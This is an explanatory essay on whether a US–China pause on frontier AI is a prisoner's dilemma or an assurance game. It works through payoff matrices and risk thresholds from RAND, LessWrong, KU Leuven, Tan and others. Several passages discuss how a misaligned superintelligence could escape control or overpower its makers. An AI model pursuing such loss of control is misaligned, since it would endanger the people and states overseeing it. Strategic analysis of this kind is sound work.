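# Is Pausing Frontier AI a Prisoner's Dilemma or an Assurance Game for States?

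## The two games and what a pause means in them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time. The companies building them want systems that can match people at most intellectual work, and some hope to go on to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers and politicians fear that people could lose control of such a system, and want governments to pause, which means to halt or strictly limit the development of more capable AI. A government considering a pause also has to consider its rivals, and the discussion is mostly about the United States and China.

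Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard descriptions of this situation. In both, racing means continuing development quickly and accepting a higher chance of catastrophe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each state wants to pause if it is confident that the other will pause too.

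### The policy dispute

Opponents of a pause usually argue from what the rival would do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this argument in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, the series argues that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, that China is still competitive, and that if China got there first, it might be able to set up a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in October 2025 that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (Pethokoukis, 2025) rejects a pre-emptive pause but urges the AI powers to start talking at once about how each would act. The same newsletter reproduces an interview in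 which a journalist asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might continue.

The argument came up again in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), replied in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) that China will not stop just because the United States does.

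Others doubt that a state that understood the danger would want to race. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt under a coalition led by the United States and China. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, philosophers at the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven defend a pause on self-interest alone. They point out that a missile mainly harms the adversary, whereas a superintelligence outside human control would threaten its developer as much as anyone. They accept that the case for racing correctly describes many arms competitions, but think it tacitly assumes that losing control of the technology would harm a state less than supremacy would benefit it.

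### What counts as a pause

"Pause" means different things across the proposals and models. The bill described in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would permanently ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. It would also commit the United States to seek international agreements. Scher and colleagues propose restricting the scale of AI training and some kinds of research, while leaving people free to use today's safe applications.

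In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a much weaker alternative to racing. Their two countries choose between an "accelerated" strategy, which gives less priority to reducing risk, and a slower, safer "baseline" strategy. One country or the other always develops artificial general intelligence in the end.

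This difference affects what a mutual pause is worth. After a real halt, nobody has won and each state keeps roughly the position it had. When both countries in the RAND model hold back, they still race, but more slowly, and each has an even chance of losing. A government could reasonably welcome one arrangement and refuse the other.

### How the games work

Each game has two players, State A and State B. Each state chooses to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. A payoff is a number that is higher the more a state values an outcome. A state's payoff is T if it races alone, R if both pause, P if both race and S if it pauses alone.

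A state's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other state. A dominant strategy is a choice that is the best reply to everything the other state might do. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither state gains by changing its choice alone.

The payoffs below come from Clifton (2020), *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Clifton's prisoner's dilemma uses negative payoffs. Adding three to each makes the two games easier to compare and does not change either state's best reply. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

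**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both states pause, each gets 2. If A races while B pauses, A gets 3, the payoff for reaching the decisive technology unopposed, and B gets 0. If B races while A pauses, the payoffs are reversed. If both race, each gets 1.

If A expects B to pause, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by pausing. If A expects B to race, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, and by the same reasoning it is B's. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives each state 1, although each would get 2 if both paused. This result follows from the payoff ordering T > R > P > S. Trust does not help, because a state that is certain its rival will pause still gains by racing.

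**Assurance game**

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The mutual pause is now worth 3 to each state, and racing alone is worth only 2. With AI, this could be because a state that races alone may still destroy itself. A mutual race is still worth 1 to each state, and pausing while the rival races is still worth 0.

If A expects B to pause, A does best by pausing, which yields 3 instead of 2. If A expects B to race, A does best by racing, which yields 1 instead of 0. Neither choice is dominant. The game has two equilibria, the mutual pause and the mutual race. Both states prefer the pause, but they can still end up racing if each expects the other to race. The general ordering is R > T ≥ P > S, where T may equal P because racing alone need not be better than racing when the other state also races.

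Clifton separates two motives for defecting, which here means racing. "Greed" is T − R, what a state gains by racing instead of pausing when its rival pauses. "Fear" is P − S, what it gains by racing instead of pausing when its rival races. Both are positive in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the assurance game greed is negative and fear is still positive.

Much of the policy argument therefore does not bear on which game states are in. Pausing alone is the worst outcome in both tables, so Castro's warning that China would carry on after an American halt could be right even if the game is an assurance game. The games differ in whether a state prefers racing alone to pausing together, and people who argue from the rival's behaviour often leave out that comparison. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, found the same omission in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways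 near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built and if both built, and concluded that Britain should build, but did not mention the possibility that neither would.

States could also rank the outcomes differently. In Harmony, pausing is best for each state whatever the other does, so no agreement is necessary. In Deadlock, both states prefer the mutual race to the mutual pause, so neither would gain from an agreement to pause. Jervis also notes that if mutual defection is the worst outcome, the game becomes Chicken, in which each side tries to frighten the other into giving way.

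Part of ITIF's case fits Deadlock. Castro also argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, while many of the gravest risks remain speculative. Those arguments would count against a pause even if China stopped too. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) relays relevant advice from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that an observer who sees conflict should first suspect Deadlock, and only then ask why the parties missed a common interest.

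### Where the games come from

Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in January 1950, as an experiment. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, describes how two people played it a hundred times for pennies. Equilibrium play would have earned one player nothing and the other 50 cents, while steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They finished with 40 and 65 cents, well above the equilibrium but short of full cooperation. Dresher and Flood took this as evidence against the equilibrium theory. John Nash, whose theory it was, objected that a hundred linked rounds amount to one large game, in which a player can punish a betrayal later.

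The prisoners' story came a few months later. Rasmusen (2005) traces it to notes that the mathematician Albert Tucker wrote in May 1950. The police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. If one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the partner gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate sentence, which is worse than the light one they would get if both stayed silent.

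The stag hunt is much older. The eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them could leave to chase a rabbit. Kenneth Waltz used the parable in 1959 to show why states fail to achieve common aims without a government above them, but Oye notes that Rousseau had meant it to show that people could cooperate, at least while they shared a need.

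The name "assurance" comes from economics. In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, Sen (1967) studied how much a society should save and contrasted a many-person prisoner's dilemma, the "isolation paradox", with an "assurance problem". Hammond (2008) explains in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* that in the isolation paradox each person does better by defecting even when everyone else cooperates, whereas in the assurance problem cooperating is the best reply once everyone else cooperates. Without enough confidence that others will cooperate, people in the assurance problem defect.

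Jervis brought the contrast into the study of security. He printed the two payoff matrices side by side and asked what would make states more likely to cooperate in each. Some of his answers concern payoffs, such as a smaller gain from exploiting the other side or a smaller loss from being exploited. Another is a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate.

### Why the label matters

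A treaty serves a different purpose in each game. In a prisoner's dilemma, it has to change the payoffs. Suppose a state that races while its rival pauses faces a penalty worth two points. T in the first table then falls from 3 to 1, below the 2 that each state gets from a mutual pause, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game. But somebody has to detect the violation and impose the penalty, and there is no authority above states to do it.

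Repeating the game can sometimes replace an enforcer, as Nash saw, because each side can threaten to race later if the other races now. Oye adds the condition that one round must not change the payoffs of later rounds, and AI may well not meet it. Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence as a one-time event that ends the game, leaving the loser no later round in which to retaliate. They find that cooperation can still survive if that event is unlikely in any one round and steady restraint yields higher payoffs in the meantime than a mutual race.

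In an assurance game, the payoffs already favour a mutual pause, so the agreement has to give each state confidence that its rival will pause. Inspection is useful in both games. It tells the parties to a prisoner's dilemma when to punish a violation. In an assurance game, inspectors' reports can be enough to sustain the pause, since a state that sees its rival pausing wants to pause too. Jervis makes this point about arms control but cautions that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee a rival's future intentions. Governments change, and leaders cannot bind their successors. Scher and colleagues make verification central to their proposed halt because the parties would not trust one another.

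Wagner (1983) argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that both games are usually inadequate models of the conflicts people use them to explain, and called for better models of how agreements hold without a central enforcer. The criticism applies to AI because governments can watch each other, bargain and change course, and a four-cell table shows none of this. But to fill in the table, advocates have to state which outcome a state would prefer, which they often fail to do when arguing about a pause.

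### The beliefs that decide which game it is

A government has to estimate its payoffs by judging how likely a race is to end in catastrophe. If it puts the chance at zero, racing alone means winning, and the payoff from that (T) is well above the payoff from a real mutual halt (R). As the estimate rises, T falls while R stays the same, and the probability at which they are equal is the risk threshold. Two governments with the same estimate can still be in different games if one values victory more or minds catastrophe less.

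A government may also think losing to its rival is nearly as bad as the catastrophe. Vance worried that Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. A state that sees defeat this way might gladly stop together with its rival, but still race as soon as it doubted that the rival would stop. Jervis writes that a hunter who will starve if he does not eat today is likely to go after the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does.

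A pause also depends on how the rival sees the danger. If A has the payoffs of the assurance game and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma, B will race whatever A does, so A's best reply is to race, and mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Even if both governments are alarmed, they may still race if each doubts that the other is. To justify pausing, each must believe that its rival will pause with at least some minimum probability. This trust threshold is one half with the numbers in the second table. One of Jervis's hunters may leave his post merely because he suspects that another has not understood the situation. If he voices that suspicion, the others have more reason to fear that he will leave, and so more reason to leave first.

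## How much risk turns the dilemma into an assurance game

Calculating the risk threshold requires breaking the four payoffs down into winning, losing and catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong whose author teaches philosophy, does this with very little mathematics. It argues against the common view that the United States and China would both like to stop but cannot. In its model, racing means building superintelligence and pausing means not building it at all.

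### A threshold from four payoffs

If neither state builds, nothing changes and each gets 0. If one state builds a superintelligence first and keeps control of it, that state gets W and the other gets L, which is negative. The author supposes that the winner simply takes from the loser, so L = −W. There is also a probability p that the winner loses control. Both states then get D, the payoff from catastrophe, which is negative too. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. The payoffs are therefore:

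- Both pause: R = 0
- Race alone: T = (1 − p)W + pD
- Pause alone: S = (1 − p)L + pD
- Both race: P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD

Since L = −W, the gains and losses in the last line cancel out and P is just pD. A mutual race is thus worse than a mutual pause at any risk above zero. P is also greater than S whenever p is below 1, so a state whose rival races does better by racing too. Both of these things are true in either game, so what matters is whether T is above or below R, which is 0 here. T equals 0 when

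p = W / (W + |D|)

where |D| is the size of the loss from catastrophe, without its minus sign. This is the risk threshold. Below it the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it an assurance game.

The threshold depends only on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is:

| Catastrophe compared with winning | Risk threshold |
|---|---|
| Half as bad as winning is good | 67% |
| As bad as winning is good | 50% |
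| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and catastrophe −90, so that the threshold is 10%. The payoffs on either side of it are:

| | 5% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Race alone (T) | 5 | −10 |
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Both race (P) | −4.5 | −18 |
| Pause alone (S) | −14 | −26 |

Racing alone is a state's best outcome at 5% risk, but at 20% it is worse than a mutual pause and better than the two outcomes in which the rival races.

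The essay replies in particular to a social media post by Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives 50% only for a state that thinks catastrophe is as bad as victory is good. The essay calls it conservative to assume that catastrophe is nine times as bad, and plausible that it is ninety-nine times as bad. The nine-to-one assumption lowers the threshold to 10%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so a government that agreed with them would already have reached the threshold.

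Ash also worried about defeat. If a rival secretly built a superintelligence and kept control of it, the loser would have no way to retaliate. But L does not appear in the formula, because a state does not lose when it races alone or when both states pause. A worse defeat therefore cannot turn this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. It does make pausing alone worse, so a state that dreads defeat needs more confidence that its rival will pause before pausing itself.

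### Two assumptions that change the result

The author set L equal to −W for simplicity. If losing is less bad than winning is good, a mutual race has some value for both states, and at very low risk they prefer it to a mutual pause, which makes the game Deadlock. If losing is worth −5 and the other numbers stay the same, the game is Deadlock when the risk is below about 2.7%. It is a prisoner's dilemma from there to 10%, and the assurance game still starts at 10%.

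Another assumption is that only the first superintelligence matters, because it could defeat or prevent any later one. A second racer then adds no danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* acknowledges, in a reply to a reader, that if the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, the game would become Harmony at high levels of risk, and each state would prefer to pause whatever the other did.

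In the extreme case, each state's system has its own independent probability p of causing catastrophe. A state that joins its rival's race improves its chance of winning but adds a second possible source of catastrophe. Joining is worthwhile only while p is below W/|D|, which is about 11% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. With those payoffs, the states would be in an assurance game only if p were between 10% and 11%. Above 11%, a state would pause even if its rival raced. The truth may lie between the two cases, since a first system that got out of control might leave no time for a second.

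### RAND's one-shot model

Abraham and colleagues also find a point at which the dilemma becomes an assurance game, which they call a coordination game. But in their model, even the cautious "baseline" strategy does not halt development, and artificial general intelligence always arrives.

The country that develops the technology first gets A. The other gets B, which is smaller but still positive because the technology spreads. If both countries choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. Whenever at least one country accelerates, both lose c because of the risk of catastrophe, even if the slower country is first. This risk includes misuse and war between great powers as well as loss of control.

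A country that accelerates against a slower rival raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also loses c by accelerating. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game if it is less.

For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.3. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Being first is worth 8 points more than being second, so the gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6.

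| | c = 1 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate alone (T) | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Both baseline (R) | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 5 | 2 |
| Baseline alone (S) | 3.4 | 0.4 |

When c is 1, accelerating alone has a higher payoff than mutual restraint, and each country accelerates whatever it expects its rival to do. When c is 4, mutual restraint has the highest payoff. In both columns, a country whose rival accelerates gains 1.6 by accelerating too, because it loses c either way.

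The term c is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause each country. If that loss would be 40 points, a c of 1.6 corresponds to a 4% chance of catastrophe, which would be the risk threshold in this example.

The threshold of 1.6 is low because a country that slows down gives up only an increase in its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. It would give up much more in a halt. Abraham and colleagues do not model a halt, but their payoffs can be used to illustrate one. Suppose a mutual halt is worth 0 to each country and a country that races alone is certain to win. Racing alone is then worth 10 − c and a mutual race is worth 6 − c. With c at 4, both countries would prefer even a mutual race to the halt, which makes the game Deadlock. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is between 6 and 10, and it becomes an assurance game only when c is above 10, compared with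 1.6 under the slower-development agreement.

If the countries only slow down, each may still lose, so the loser's payoff, B, does affect the threshold. With B at 2, a cost of 1 leaves a prisoner's dilemma. If B were 6, the gain from accelerating alone would fall to 0.8, and the same cost would produce an assurance game. Ash's worry about losing is therefore a better argument against an agreement to slow down than against a halt that both sides observe.

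Abraham and colleagues list several ways their assumptions could fail. If hasty development caused minor accidents and a public backlash, accelerating might do little to improve a country's chance of being first. The gain from accelerating would then shrink, and a smaller harm would be enough to create an assurance game. A more powerful system might also bring both a larger first-mover advantage and a larger risk, in which case higher stakes alone would not show which game the countries were in.

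Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), gives catastrophic risk a similar role. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other in equilibrium. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which worsens the rivalry. Conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes cumulative dangers such as misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation.

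### The argument that racing defeats itself

The informal version of the argument is older than these models. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, pointed out that people do not build machines that are useless to them. Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that if a kind of AI would harm its makers far more than it helped them, no deep economic force would push anyone to build it, though somebody might do so by mistake. She noted that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, and needs no treaty to do so, because almost everyone can see that eating it is not in their interest.

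In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace wrote that one side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone else might sprint, and less carefully.

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race even when it is not in their interest, so she does not take the continued competition among companies and governments as a refutation of her view. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city cannot learn what is inside its own horse by watching the others hurry. This is a good answer to anyone who infers a prisoner's dilemma from the racers'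 behaviour, but it does not establish an assurance game either, and Grace leaves open what the horses contain.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) tries to settle the question using the premises of those who want to race. It grants that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. It then argues that a race under these conditions would be extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

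One is war. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to include the ability to defeat its nuclear deterrent, so a rival that saw such a system coming would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before it was finished. The rival might hold back if it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be close and nobody could be sure of winning.

Another is loss of control. An AI that could overpower a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman think such an AI would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up. In theory, AI is also hardest to control when its abilities grow that fast, and competition would leave less time to prepare.

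The remaining danger is concentration of power at home. The few people in control of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. This should worry anyone who wants to race to protect democracy, though it might not worry a ruler who expected to be among those in control.

If Katzke and Futerman are right, it is hard to raise the value of winning without also raising the danger. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they write that if the chance of disaster is "non-negligible", both countries would prefer that neither built the system. In the LessWrong model, a small chance is enough for this only if catastrophe is many times worse than winning is good.

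Their paper illustrates the conclusion with this matrix:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Payoff matrices normally list the row player's payoff first. Read that way, this matrix gives 2 to a player who cooperates alone and 0 to one who defects alone, so cooperating is best whatever the other player does, and the game is Harmony. The matrix is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game, only if each cell lists the column player's payoff first. Defecting alone is then worth 2 and cooperating alone 0, which gives the order 10 > 2 > 1 > 0. Katzke and Futerman must have intended this second reading, because they say that a state should defect if the other one does.

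In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game in four steps. They start with payoffs that an advocate of racing might accept, then revise one of them after each part of their argument. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact size.

| | Both pause (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Pause alone (S) |
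|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row is an assurance game. In the third row, racing alone and pausing together are equally good, but racing is still better than pausing if the rival races, so a cautious state would probably race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer dominant at that point, which is correct for strict dominance, though racing is still never worse than pausing.

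In this sequence, catastrophic risk lowers the payoff from a mutual race, which was already worse than a mutual pause, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff from racing alone stays at 4, although a state that raced alone could also lose control of its AI. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had lowered that payoff by one point for this risk and by another for their doubts about domination, it would have been 2, below the 3 for a mutual pause. The game would then have been an assurance game even without adding any benefits of cooperation to the payoffs.

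Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their case for a high risk on five dangers: loss of control, misuse of an AI that obeys its owners, a war to prevent a rival from getting one, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Making AI follow its users' intentions would address only loss of control. If the five dangers were independent and each had a 3% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 14%. But they count anything that kills at least 100 million people as a catastrophe, and a state might survive some disasters of that size, so the combined risk shouldn't be treated as the risk of extinction.

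They also argue that racing raises the risk. When companies replace their systems faster, researchers have less time to study each generation. Tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use if nobody can stop development when a system fails them. So a government should not estimate the risk at today's pace and assume it would be the same in a race.

Their doubts about winning concern W. A state slightly ahead of its rival might not be able to dominate it, because the rival could steal the leading system or sabotage the project, and turning better AI into military power might take years of manufacturing. If so, W is smaller than advocates of racing suppose, and the risk threshold is lower.

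*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) presents the opposite view. According to this essay, overfishing and climate change begin as prisoner's dilemmas but can become assurance games once the damage is visible and defecting is less rewarding. AI capability does not run out as fish do, there may be only one decisive round, and a rival's failures are hard to see from outside. The essay therefore ranks racing alone above a mutual pause and calls the game a permanent prisoner's dilemma. It concedes, however, that this ranking holds only if the racer can keep control of its AI. If racers expect to lose control, the payoffs move towards those of a stag hunt. Governments will act on what they believe about the prize, whether or not it is real.

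### Is extinction worse than domination?

The low thresholds all come from rating catastrophe as many times worse than victory is good. That rating seems obvious if catastrophe means everyone dies, but governments may not share it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than domination by a rival, but they leave this out of their matrices.

Risk is central to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which formalizes the argument from self-interest that philosophers at KU Leuven have made for a moratorium. The paper compares the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence with the benefit of winning safely, and allows the harm to be larger. A state can either pause, which the paper treats as fully safe, or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe.

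In this model, both states race if a catastrophe would do little enough harm, and both pause without needing any assurance if it would do enough. The model also has a region where each state pauses only if it trusts the other, and another region for states of unequal capability. Roussel and colleagues say that the trust region appears because their states choose between two policies instead of adjusting safety by degrees, and because ruin can be worse for them than geopolitical defeat. They also find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible has the same effect, since a state that races may gain nothing.

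In the simpler LessWrong model, a 15% risk of catastrophe produces an assurance game only if a government rates catastrophe as more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. A government that rated it five times as bad would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, even if it fully accepted the 15% estimate.

Katzke and Futerman assume a kind of state that might give catastrophe no special weight. In the theory of defensive realism, states put their own survival first, so being at the complete mercy of an enemy is a worst case. Human extinction is no worse, since the state is finished either way. If D equals L in the LessWrong model, where L is −W, the risk threshold is 50%, the figure Ash started from.

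In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it and that the result will be either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that considers these outcomes equally bad will choose the 10% risk and build, even though that risk falls on all of humanity.

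However, the 50% threshold assumes both that extinction and domination are equally bad and that victory is as good as domination is bad. A state that cares only about survival would gain little from victory if a reliable pause kept it safe. If victory were only a tenth as good as extinction or domination is bad, the threshold would be about 9%. If victory were worth nothing beyond safety, any risk of catastrophe would be a reason not to race against a rival that was certain to pause.

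The American government in the example builds because holding back is not safe. If an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5%, the government would do better to stop, even though its values and its 10% estimate of the risk from its own project had not changed. For a state of this kind, the risk threshold is the chance that it will be destroyed or dominated despite the pause. A government that expects any agreement to fail will therefore need a much higher estimate of the danger from AI before it prefers to stop.

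Some states want more than survival. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that winning could be at least as good as doom is bad, because the winner could devote everything within humanity's reach to its own values. If winning were twice as good as doom is bad, the risk threshold would be 67%. The reader added that a leader might hope to escape death from old age if superintelligence came soon enough. The author replied that government officials do not think about life extension in this context, though heads of AI companies very well might. Grace had described the same temptation in 2022, writing that a delay might not matter to posterity but could deprive people alive now of their chance at a very long life.

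There are also good reasons to think domination is less bad than extinction. A conquered population is still alive and may one day recover its freedom, and a victorious rival might share many of its values. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere and said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. They call this position extreme and do not rely on it. They also cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that a threat to humanity is a threat to every state, because no state can outlive the human race. His argument makes extinction as bad as the destruction of one's own state, but not worse.

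Which game a government faces may depend on whose losses it counts. For most citizens, foreign domination would be terrible but survivable. The people at the top might lose their power, their freedom and perhaps their lives, so for them it could be almost as bad as extinction. Grace made a similar point in her 2023 essay, that whether Meta beats Microsoft may hardly matter to the public but can matter a great deal to the researchers and investors involved. At the same level of risk, a government could therefore face an assurance game if it is thinking of its population and a prisoner's dilemma if it is thinking of its own hold on power.

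## The argument that shared risk does not stop a race

The risk thresholds for an assurance game come from comparing racing alone with pausing together. Neither outcome is available to a state whose rival is already racing. It can only join the race or stay out, and staying out does not protect it if the rival's AI causes a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) formalizes this observation and concludes that making a shared catastrophe larger does nothing to deter a race.

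### Why the catastrophe cancels out

Tan, who works in finance, adapts earlier models of firms competing to be first with a new technology. Two equally matched states are developing artificial general intelligence, and the race ends when one of them deploys it. That state becomes the leader and the other the follower. If the system is safe, it is worth V, and the follower gets a share s of V. Tan expects s to be close to zero, because the leader would dominate every field. Deploying costs the leader I. With probability p the system is misaligned, and each state loses D in the resulting catastrophe, where D is positive in this model. Safety research lowers p over time, but a state that waits gains nothing from this if its rival deploys first.

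The payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − p)(1 − s)V − pD − I
- Follower: (1 − p)sV − pD

Both contain −pD, so it drops out when a state compares them. Leading is worth more than following whenever V is above

I / ((1 − p)(1 − 2s))

The preemption threshold, the point at which a state would deploy, does not depend on D, the damage a failed system would cause. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". A state would deploy at the same point whether it expected a failed system to cause a recession or human extinction.

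A state with no rival would instead ask whether deploying was better than leaving things as they are. The leader's payoff is above zero only if V is above

(I + pD) / ((1 − p)(1 − s))

This survival threshold does rise with D. When V lies between the two thresholds, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", a state deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, deploying costs 8, the follower gets nothing and the technology is worth 15.

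| | D = 40 | D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption threshold | 10 | 10 |
| Survival threshold | 20 | 110 |
| Leader's payoff | −4 | −76 |
| Follower's payoff | −8 | −80 |

Leading beats following by 4 points in both columns. The larger catastrophe raises only the survival threshold, so the suicide region runs from 10 to 110 instead of 10 to 20. Tan's proposition about this widening subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but its conclusion still follows from the formulas.

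A state may also believe it is more careful than its rival. Suppose D is 40 and the state puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% from its own system and 30% from its rival's. Deploying first then lowers the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth 4, and the preemption threshold falls from 10 to 5. With D at 400, this "saviour premium" is worth 40, and the state would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from going first. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If both states think this way, fear of catastrophe speeds up the race. By the same formula, a state that trusted its rival's safety work more than its own would hold back.

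In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan writes that Washington and Beijing both understand the danger but consider certain defeat worse. The model does not depend on that assumption, because its follower gets about zero if the leader's AI is safe, which is no worse than if nobody had deployed. Counting subjugation as a loss would lower the preemption threshold further.

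### Smaller disasters and Tan's two remedies

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not stop the race, although some people expect one to frighten governments into cooperating. Tan's examples include a financial crash set off by a trading system and a new pathogen that terrorists design with AI. Such a disaster might convince both states that D is larger than they had thought, but D does not affect the preemption threshold, and a larger D gives a state that thinks it is the safer developer a reason to hurry. In this model, a disaster helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs.

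But a disaster could also change p, and p does not cancel completely, because the leader gets the prize only if its system works. If the states in the example raised their estimate of p from 20% to 60%, the preemption threshold would rise from 10 to 20, which is more than the technology is worth, so neither would deploy. The effect is weak when the prize is very large. A technology worth 1,000 would still be worth deploying first at a 99% risk. Tan's prediction is therefore most plausible for states that think the winner will control the world.

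One of Tan's remedies, private liability, puts an extra cost on the leader alone. Before deploying, a developer would have to place collateral in escrow or in a catastrophe bond, and would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's formula, however, the leader pays only if the system proves misaligned. The follower does not pay, so this cost does not cancel. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D would make the leader wait as long as a planner who counted both states' losses. When the winner takes everything, a liability of D is enough to close the suicide region, because the leader then waits until deploying is worthwhile for itself.

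Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Liability is better suited to severe disasters that people would survive, though even smaller collateral would raise the preemption threshold somewhat. Liability also requires someone who can hold the collateral and refuse to return it. A government can do this to a company, but no authority can do it to the United States or China.

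The other remedy is to share the prize. A treaty would oblige the leader to pass on part of its gains, and the suicide region closes when the follower's share reaches

pD / (I + 2pD)

In the example, the required share is one third when D is 40 and about 48% when D is 400. It approaches one half as the catastrophe grows, and an equal split removes any gain from going first. However, a leader that dominates its rival in every field could refuse to hand over the rival's share. Joint control of the system before deployment might solve this, but states that could agree to joint control could probably also agree not to race.

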